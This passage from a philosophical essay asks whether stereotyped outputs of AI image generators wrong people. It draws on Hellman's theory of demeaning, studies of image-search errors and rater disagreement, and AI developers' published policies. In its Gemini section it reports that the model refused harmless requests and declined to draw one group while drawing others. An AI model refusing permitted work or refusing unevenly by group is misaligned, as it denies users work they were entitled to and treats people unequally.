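The reply is weaker for harsher traits, partly because it is less clear what counts as accurate. Suppose a country has a million adults, 100,000 of them from a minority, and 1,000 adults are convicted of a crime in a year, 300 of them from the minority. A model that mirrors the convictions will show members of the minority in about 30 of 100 pictures of "a criminal". But only 0.3 percent of the minority were convicted, so 100 accurate pictures of its members would most likely include no one who was convicted. Both sets are accurate, yet a viewer who sees only the first may take it as information about what the minority is like. Conviction rates also reflect whom the police stop and whom the courts convict, so a model that matches them may still misrepresent who commits crimes.

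Viewers are especially likely to make this mistake about dangerous traits. According to Saul, Leslie thinks people readily generalize from a few frightening cases if they believe the members of a group share a hidden nature. A single attack can convince people that Muslims are terrorists, while one fatal explosion doesn't convince anybody that office chairs explode. Often the weaker claim about most of the group is false too. Someone who says "Engineers are men" can retreat to the true claim that most engineers are men. But Haslanger points out that someone who says that Black people are violent and then retreats to "most" has only replaced one falsehood with another.

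The message is also worse, because calling people criminals by nature can meet Hellman's standard, unlike a picture of a male engineer. Suppose a police department uses a mirroring model to illustrate a leaflet about locking doors, and the only burglar shown is a Black man. The department has power over Black residents, and it could have shown a masked figure in gloves, because the advice doesn't depend on the burglar's race. If residents complained, saying that the model draws burglars in the correct proportions would be a poor answer.

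## How to tell what an output means, and who decides

If residents complained about the burglar on the leaflet, the police might reply that the leaflet is about locks. The residents would answer that it presents Black men as burglars. Both sides can agree on what the picture shows and on the crime figures, so more data won't settle the dispute. A skeptic may conclude that meaning is a matter of opinion. If so, a wrong that depends on meaning looks arbitrary, because its existence depends on whom we ask.

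### Hellman on mistaken interpretations

Hellman thinks the meaning of a law or practice is objective and doesn't depend on what any particular people take it to mean. An interpreter has to look for the best reading of it in its culture, and can get it wrong. In *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that upheld segregated railway cars, the Supreme Court denied that segregation had a denigrating meaning. The Court was mistaken, which would hardly be possible if the people in charge determined what segregation meant.

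In her book, she says that interpretation depends on the speaker, the context and the words. The correct reading is the one people would reach under ideal conditions for judging. Meaning depends on human conventions, since spitting on someone wouldn't express contempt without them, but majority opinion doesn't determine it, and everyone could be wrong about it at once.

She doesn't describe the ideal conditions in detail. This hardly matters for segregation, whose meaning is obvious to anyone who knows the history. It matters more when people who know the history still disagree about what something means.

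Affirmative action is such a case. In 1995 the Supreme Court considered a federal program that favored minority contractors. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that such programs mark minorities as inferior by implying that they can't compete without help. Justice John Paul Stevens complained that the majority couldn't tell a "No Trespassing" sign from a welcome mat. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had already argued that affirmative action, unlike segregation, is not a public insult. Hellman cites these arguments to show that lawyers already care about what policies express. But her theory also implies that either Thomas or Stevens misread the policy, and it is hard to say what fact he missed.

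She could answer that interpretation takes judgment as well as knowledge. Historians with the same archives disagree about why a war began, but few conclude that it had no causes. She could also accept that ideal interpreters would sometimes disagree, and that the policy has no settled meaning when they do. That would not make every meaning arbitrary, just as borderline cases of baldness don't make every judgment about who is bald a matter of opinion.

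A more serious worry is that people may decide whether a policy is fair before they decide what it means. Someone who thinks affirmative action is just will see it as welcoming, and someone who thinks it unjust will see it as insulting. If interpretation always worked this way, an act's meaning could not explain why the act was wrong, because we would need to know it was wrong before interpreting it. Spitting on someone is a counterexample, since we can tell that it expresses contempt without knowing whether the target deserved it. But conventions about spitting are much firmer than any about pictures of engineers. People may find a message in such a picture because they already object to how few women work in engineering.

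The leaflet is easier to interpret than the economist's picture of the engineer. It comes from the police, it is about crime, and people have long portrayed Black men as criminals. All of this supports the residents' reading, and the police can cite only their purpose, which is compatible with that reading. The picture has no such context, and it isn't clear who the speaker is.

### Being demeaned and feeling offended

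On Hellman's theory, people can be demeaned without feeling it, as Rosa Parks may have been, and can feel demeaned when they haven't been. Hellman mentions the scholar Rachel Bayefsky's observation that white Southerners complained of humiliation when they had to associate with Black people as equals. Their feelings may have been sincere, but equal treatment didn't demean them.

Taking offense can be evidence that an act was demeaning, but it isn't proof. People who have often been the target of a stereotype may notice it where others don't. An early draft of *Measuring stereotype harm from machine learning errors* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2023), a paper on image search, drew on this idea. It compared some software errors to microaggressions, small slights that can hurt even when nobody intends them. It argued that researchers should look to what members of the stereotyped group report,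 partly because people have long dismissed women's emotions as a source of knowledge.

Even so, a reliable witness can be wrong. Members of a group may also disagree, which is one reason it is hard to give anyone authority over how a model depicts the group.

### The experiments on image search errors

The later version of the paper, *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), reports several studies of software that labels the objects in photographs. The errors studied were false positives, such as a search for "oven" that returns a photograph with no oven.

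The first study asked 80 people which of 80 kinds of object Americans associate with women or men. Only 13 were called stereotypical by more than half of the people who judged them. Handbags (21 of 23 people) and ovens (12 of 23) counted as stereotypically female. Nobody associated keyboards with either sex, although earlier researchers had treated a link between men and keyboards as a stereotype. When a meaning depends on convention, the fact that nobody recognizes it is strong evidence that it doesn't exist, though Hellman could say that the participants missed something.

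In the next study, 600 online participants, half of them women, looked at a page of search results and imagined that it came from their own phone. In the version with ovens, the page showed five photographs that contained an oven and three that didn't. For one group, the three errors were photographs of women, which reinforced a stereotype. For another, they were photographs of men, which violated it. A third group saw the same photographs as the first, but the search was for "bowl", so the errors were neutral. Other participants saw a version with hair dryers and toothbrushes.

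Wang and colleagues then measured participants' beliefs, attitudes and behavior. For example, they asked participants who uses ovens, how competent women are and how they felt about women. They also had participants label and caption new pictures. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant differences between the groups.

Another 100 people rated how personally harmful they found each kind of error, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). The errors included men with neckties and women with ovens. In a further study, 300 people rated how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed a wider range of errors made them feel, also from 0 to 9. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for errors that reinforced a stereotype. Differences marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

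| Participants and comparison | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, against neutral errors | 0.62 | 1.06 | 0.18 (n.s.) |
| 100 people, against stereotype-violating errors | 0.28 (n.s.) | 0.73 | −0.16 (n.s.) |
| 300 people, against neutral errors | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 300 people, against stereotype-violating errors | about 0 (n.s.) | 0.25 | −0.34 |

These results support the claim that stereotype-reinforcing errors feel worse than neutral ones, especially to women. The comparison with stereotype-violating errors is less clear, because women and men reacted in opposite directions in the larger study.

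The studies found no change in beliefs, attitudes or behavior, but they may have missed one. Participants saw a single page of results, and Wang and colleagues suspect that such effects are too diffuse and slow for an experiment like theirs to detect. They also cite earlier research in which biased search results slightly changed people's estimates of how many women work in an occupation. The people who reported harm were not the people whose beliefs were tested, so the studies don't show that anyone felt harmed while her beliefs stayed the same.

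### Why a felt injury is not a no-effect wrong

The errors in these experiments seemed to bother women without changing how anyone thought of them. But feeling upset is itself an effect, and on Chien and Danks's account it can be part of the harm, so the experiments are not an example of a wrong without effects. Someone who believes outputs can wrong people only through their effects can accept every number in the table.

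Hellman's theory would have been no weaker if the women had felt nothing, because ratings of felt harm cannot settle whether an output wrongs people apart from its effects.

The ratings may still help show what an error means. Reporting a bowl that isn't in a photograph is just as false as reporting an oven that isn't there. If women mind the oven more, they are probably responding to what it suggests about women rather than to the mistake itself. That is evidence that the error carries a message people can recognize. But the message may be that women belong in kitchens, which leaves the question Sheinman raised for Hellman of whether a claim about gender roles ranks women as less important.

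It is also unclear whether ratings of "personal harm" measure hurt, since some participants may have judged the errors objectionable without feeling hurt by them. Wang and colleagues also asked some participants how harmful the errors were to society, and the two sets of answers were extremely similar.

One result led Wang and colleagues to rely less on felt harm. Participants, especially men, found it worse when the software wrongly detected something like lipstick on a man than on a woman. Wang and colleagues suggest that the men may have felt their masculinity threatened, or that the reaction reflects hostility to transgender people. If so, they think, developers should give these complaints less weight. Many readers will agree, but discounting the men's discomfort requires first judging what the error means and whether the discomfort is justified, and here the researchers made that judgment.

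None of these experiments tests the accuracy defense, because every error was a false label. They don't show how women react to a set of images that matches the workforce.

### How Stable Diffusion users saw themselves

In *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) studied images of people made by Stable Diffusion 2.1. This was the latest free version when they used it in late 2023, so their results describe an older system. They showed 133 online participants 50 generated images of "a person", and each participant arranged 20 of them in eight rows, from most to least like what they had expected.

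Ghosh and colleagues also measured how typical each image was for the model by calculating how closely it resembled the other 49. The image that participants most often put in the top two rows ranked only 40th of the 50 for typicality. The third most typical image appeared in 74 arrangements and was in the bottom two rows in 55 of them.

They then interviewed 14 users from countries including Mexico, Egypt and Bangladesh about images meant to show people of their nationality or gender. Some found stereotypes or felt that the model had left out people like them. Ghosh and colleagues report that people with marginalized identities, such as people of color in the US and nonbinary people, had the worst experiences, and that some images angered them.

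The ranking task measured whether images fitted people's expectations, not whether they demeaned anyone. A user may not see herself in a picture that expresses nothing about her worth. The interviews tell us more about meaning, since people could explain what they objected to. But there were only one or two interviewees per country, and Ghosh and colleagues decline to treat them as spokespeople for their cultures. If a Mexican woman objects to a picture, that is a reason to look at it again, but it doesn't show that Mexican women in general would object.

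### How much raters disagree

Larger studies show how hard it would be to get such a verdict. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues recruited 637 people in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity to judge 1,000 generated images alongside the requests that produced them. At least 20 people judged each image, rating separately how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would find it.

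Raters' overall agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Women tended to give slightly higher ratings than men. For a woman and a man picked at random, the probability that the woman's rating was higher was about 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Women agreed with one another only about 4 percent better than they agreed with men, so a developer who wanted to defer to women's reading of these images would not find a shared one. The corresponding figure was 12 percent for Black raters and nearly 40 percent for the youngest Black raters.

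These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement about ordinary outputs, because Rastogi and colleagues chose images that had divided earlier raters. The 0.24 also doesn't measure how much people disagree about what is demeaning, because the researchers asked whether images were harmful, and some of the images were violent or sexual.

The 450 images in the bias category are more relevant to that question. Raters trained in safety policies often judged these images safe when the more diverse raters found them harmful. The training may have taught them to overlook stereotypes, or they may have applied a stricter standard for harm. Rastogi and colleagues can't separate the effects of training from those of background because they don't know the trained raters' demographics.

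Deciding by majority would bring back the skeptic's worry about arbitrariness. Safety evaluations often use only three to five raters per image. Suppose 40 percent of all potential raters think a certain picture is demeaning. A majority of a randomly chosen panel of five would still vote that it is about 32 percent of the time, so the verdict would depend partly on who was chosen.

The raters' comments may be more useful than their scores. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report apparently on the same data, quotes a woman who objected to an image of a secretary. She wrote that "A secretary does not have to be a woman", then complained about the provocative pose, the heels and the raised skirt. Her first objection would apply to any picture of a female secretary. Her second is about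 details that present this one as a sexual object, and other people can check whether she is right by looking at the picture.

Few studies systematically collect reasons like these, and people may not give them when asked how harmful an image is. On average, every group in the 2024 report thought the images would be more harmful to others than to themselves, but raters may have been predicting other people's feelings rather than interpreting the pictures. Researchers could better test Hellman's view by asking people what a picture conveys and why, letting them hear each other's reasons, and then asking again. If their readings converged, that would be some evidence that the picture had a meaning they could be right or wrong about. If well-informed people remained divided, the picture might have no settled meaning, and it would be hard to claim that it demeaned anyone.

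## What a duty not to demean would ask of AI developers

If developers have a duty not to demean people, they need to know which outputs it covers, and the rival accounts of the wrong give different answers. Developers can't wait for people to agree about what a picture means, because users are already asking for pictures of engineers and the model has to draw someone.

### Five cases

The table applies four views to outputs that stereotype women. The wrong could lie in the output's effects, in a demeaning message (in Hellman's sense), in someone's disrespect for women, or in the output itself lowering women's standing.

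| Case | Effects | Message | Attitude | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human sees the output | No wrong | No wrong unless someone with power uses it | Any fault is in how the developer chose the default | No wrong |
| Only a committed bigot sees it | No wrong if he stays the same | Wrong only if it ranks women and has power behind it | He does wrong if he endorses it | No wrong |
| A caption corrects the stereotype | Depends on whether viewers absorb the caption | Usually no wrong, but some pictures are beyond correction | Depends on why the developer added it | Less likely to lower standing |
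| A rare output, or a default that millions see | The default usually matters more | A rare output can demean if its content is bad enough | Keeping a known default is worse than missing a rare fault | Only the default could lower standing |
| Half the engineers are women, but they look like tokens | Unknown without evidence | Can demean despite the even numbers | Suspect if the developer only wanted to pass an audit | Wrong only if people treat the set as a standard |

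Developers produce many outputs that nobody sees. Suppose an automated test generates 10,000 pictures of engineers, counts the women and deletes the pictures. Women have no complaint about those pictures under any of the views, and running the test shows some concern for women. But if the developer instead used the pictures to train its next model, they could affect people who never saw them.

The views disagree most about a bigot who can't become any more prejudiced. Suppose he asks for pictures of women failing at engineering, laughs at them alone and deletes them. Someone who simply adds up well-being would have to count his amusement in favor of the pictures. On the attitude view, he does something wrong and a developer that knowingly supplies the pictures helps him do it, so the developer has a reason to refuse even if refusing protects nobody. But a satirist or a researcher might make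 the same request without endorsing anything. A developer that acted on this reason would need its model to infer users' motives, and the model would often get them wrong.

For captions, the message view gives roughly the same advice as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In one example in the October 2025 version, a user asks for propaganda that dehumanizes an ethnic group, with an explanation of why it is harmful. The model may quote a line only if it identifies the line as propaganda. In another example, a user wants a pamphlet recruiting for the terrorist group ISIS, which OpenAI prohibits even with a disclaimer. Labeling the quotation presents it as an example to examine, but a recruiter could use the pamphlet just as easily with a disclaimer on it. A caption under a picture of a male engineer that gives the share of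 women in the job would probably cancel any suggestion that only men do it. An effects-only theorist would still want to know whether people read the caption and what happens once someone crops it out.

Even rare outputs occur often when many people use a model. If one picture in 100,000 is demeaning and users request 10 million pictures a day, the model produces 100 demeaning pictures daily. A single output can also be demeaning without being part of a pattern. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) discusses the case in which Google Photos labeled an image of Black people "gorillas". Neither the word nor the photograph was objectionable alone, but racists have long compared Black people to gorillas, so pairing the two once was enough to demean. By contrast, a picture of a male engineer can convey a message about women only as one of many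 such pictures.

In a balanced set of pictures with token women, the men might point at the drawings while the women look on. A developer could catch this by comparing what the men and women are doing. A viewer who suspects that the women are there to fill a quota is harder to deal with. He may find even a well-made set condescending, much as Justice Thomas found affirmative action.

### What Google's correction conveyed

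Correcting stereotyped outputs can also offend people. In February 2024, Google suspended the Gemini app's ability to generate images of people, three weeks after introducing it. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) describes public outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where it clearly shouldn't. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. He apologized and promised extensive testing before the feature returned. According to Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that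 some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", and promised new product guidelines and better evaluations.

Raghavan wanted variety because it would be useful. Gemini has users all over the world, he wrote, and someone who asks for pictures of football players or a person walking a dog may not want everyone in them to have the same ethnicity. He didn't claim that uniform pictures would wrong the people they left out or perpetuate inequality.

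Critics of Gemini took its pictures to mean that Google thought white people didn't belong in them. Anyone who accepts that reading can't easily claim that a set of images showing only male engineers conveys nothing because no one intended it to. But a critic of stereotypes who says that intentions don't determine meaning can't excuse Google by pointing to its good intentions.

The two messages need not be equally bad. On Hellman's theory, Gemini's pictures probably didn't demean white people, who don't face a wider system of exclusion. The refusals are harder to excuse because the model turned down requests for pictures of one group and granted them for others, which is close to the unequal treatment Hellman's theory addresses. The pictures of Black Nazi soldiers might also insult the regime's Black victims, since they obscure whom it persecuted.

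By the summer of 2025, Google's image models were generating images of people again. Imagen 4 Fast erred toward men in Contreras's audit, while Gemini 2.5 erred toward women when van der Linden and colleagues had it write about software developers. These are different products, and newer models may do better, but Google had evidently not settled on a consistent policy by then.

### Fixing one harm can worsen another

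Part of the difficulty is that AI systems can cause representational harms other than stereotyping. Katzman and colleagues studied software that tags photographs with words and distinguished four kinds of representational harm. A tagger can stereotype a group, demean it, erase it by failing to recognize its members or what matters to them, or reify it by treating its boundaries as natural and fixed. The researchers argue that a remedy for one of these harms can make another worse.

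The simplest way to stop a tagger from reifying gender is to remove all the gender tags. But a photograph of suffragists marching might then get only the tags "people", "walking" and "street", which are correct but omit that these are women protesting how society treats women. Developers could likewise remove a stereotype by giving photographs of Black and white football players similar tags, but Katzman and colleagues point out that this can deny the part race plays in the players' lives. Filters have the same problem. When the blogging site Tumblr banned adult content, it also removed posts from queer communities.

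These examples don't show how often a remedy backfires or by how much. They concern tagging, but the same conflict arises for image generators. A model that showed half the suffragists as men would avoid one stereotype about political protest but hide what the protest was about.

Katzman and colleagues think the appropriate remedy can depend at least partly on the intended use. A social media company might remove a tag that could demean people. A developer making descriptions for blind users might keep it, on the grounds that leaving groups out would be worse than an occasional wrong tag.

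### Five policies for an unspecified engineer

Mirroring is the natural policy for someone who wants a sample. But 41 percent of users who ask for four images of workers in the occupation that is 20 percent women will see only men. Balancing reduces that figure to about 6 percent (0.5⁴), although it misleads anyone who takes the pictures as a sample.

A developer might try to compromise by mirroring the workforce but replacing one man with a woman in any set of four images that has no women. Mirrored sets average 0.8 women, and the replacements add an average of 0.41. The total is 1.21 women per set, or about 30 percent, compared with 20 percent in the workforce. So the developer can't both match the workforce and include a woman in every set, at least when sets are this small.

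Another policy is to treat requests differently, for example by mirroring for the economist and balancing for a careers leaflet. This fits Katzman and colleagues' advice, but the model has to infer how the picture will be used from a few words. Raghavan thinks a request that specifies a type of person or a historical setting should get an accurate picture, while a dog walker can be anyone. A request for a present-day engineer falls between these two cases, since there are statistics about engineers but no single correct way to draw one.

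The model could also ask the user whom to show. Asking respects the user's choice and makes her more responsible for the result, but it is tedious for someone who wants a quick illustration and doesn't care who is in it. It also suggests that an engineer's gender matters, and a menu offering only "man" or "woman" would reify gender in Katzman and colleagues' sense.

A chatbot can easily state the statistics in a sentence under the picture, but the developer still has to choose which figures to give. The sentence is also lost when someone copies the picture into a slide, and it would be absurd under a drawing for a child's birthday card.

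None of the theories clearly supports one of these five over the others. The effects view could justify an exact share of women, but only with evidence that nobody has yet collected. The message view offers more guidance about who gives orders in a picture than about how many women appear. On the attitude view, a developer that takes women's interests seriously could reasonably adopt any of the five. The standing view mainly supports extra care with customers such as hospitals and schools, whose pictures people may treat as official.

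### What developers have published

OpenAI's strictest rule in this area, set out in the October 2025 *Model Spec*, prohibits hateful content about protected groups, including "any language that demeans or dehumanizes". Neither users nor companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override it. A neutral picture of a male engineer would hardly count as hateful, so the rule does little about what models depict by default.

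The rule also differs from Hellman's theory in treating groups symmetrically. The model should refuse to write "no white people" in a roommate advertisement, though it may write "no parents". Hellman would probably doubt that one person looking for a roommate has the power to demean white people, even if the advertisement is objectionable for other reasons.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's hard rules mostly in terms of effects. It describes them as mostly prohibitions on behavior that could contribute to catastrophes or physical harm, break the law, or undermine the order of priority among instructions. A demeaning joke that one person reads in private usually does none of these. The ban on demeaning language is therefore easier to justify by appealing to respect than by OpenAI's general reasons for hard rules.

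OpenAI has cited the effects of stereotypes as a reason for evaluating content. An old copy of its safety page, preserved by the tracking site ConductAtlas, describes evaluating content to "avoid reinforcing biases or stereotypes". ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a reorganization of the page in August 2026, so that line may no longer be there.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies less on rules. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgment in its model, Claude, and by good values it means "genuine care and ethical motivation" along with practical wisdom. It also ranks being ethical above being helpful when the two conflict. This approach is closest to the attitude view, except that the model, rather than the developer, is supposed to care. Anthropic acknowledges that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate than rules. This is a real drawback for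 stereotypes, because an auditor can check whether a model follows a rule about who appears in its pictures more easily than whether it cares.

Published rules also help show what a company is responsible for. OpenAI says that a public target for model behavior lets people tell whether a behavior is a bug or a feature. If a model stereotypes people in violation of its developer's rules, the developer may only have failed to train it properly, but if the rules permit the stereotype, the developer has openly accepted it.

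### How much the wrong weighs

Even if stereotyped outputs wrong people, developers have to weigh that wrong against accuracy, usefulness and users' choices. Simply adding up the wrongs leads to absurd results. Suppose a country has 400,000 women engineers, and each private picture of a male engineer wrongs all of them. A million pictures would then add up to 400 billion wrongs. Making those pictures would be one of the worst things anyone has ever done, unless each wrong weighed almost nothing.

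A defender of the strong claim could reply that the pattern wrongs each woman once, however many pictures it contains. Or she could follow Anderson and Pildes and refuse to add up expressive harms at all. Either reply avoids the absurd total, but a developer would still not know how much accuracy to give up.

Many cases can be settled without knowing exactly how much weight the duty has. If a user asks for a picture of one engineer and has no preference, even a weak reason may be enough to draw a woman, because the user loses nothing. A weak reason would not justify changing a historian's picture of an engineering firm's board in 1950, because the change would defeat the picture's purpose. The case for changing the police leaflet about burglary is strong, because its message is serious and the change would not make the leaflet less useful.

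Users' choices are harder to weigh because a user can waive only her own complaint. In the *Model Spec*, a short, balding professor asks the model to roast him, and OpenAI wants it to comply. He is the only target, so his consent removes most of the objection. A woman who asks for jokes about women's incompetence can't consent for other women. That may partly explain why users can override OpenAI's rule against ordinary abuse but not its rule about protected groups. It can't be the whole explanation, because the abuse rule also seems to let a user request mockery of an absent coworker who hasn't consented.

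When a developer is unsure whether a picture would demean anyone, having the model refuse has drawbacks too, as Gemini's refusals of harmless requests showed. The user gets no picture, and if the model won't draw a particular group, its members may reasonably object.
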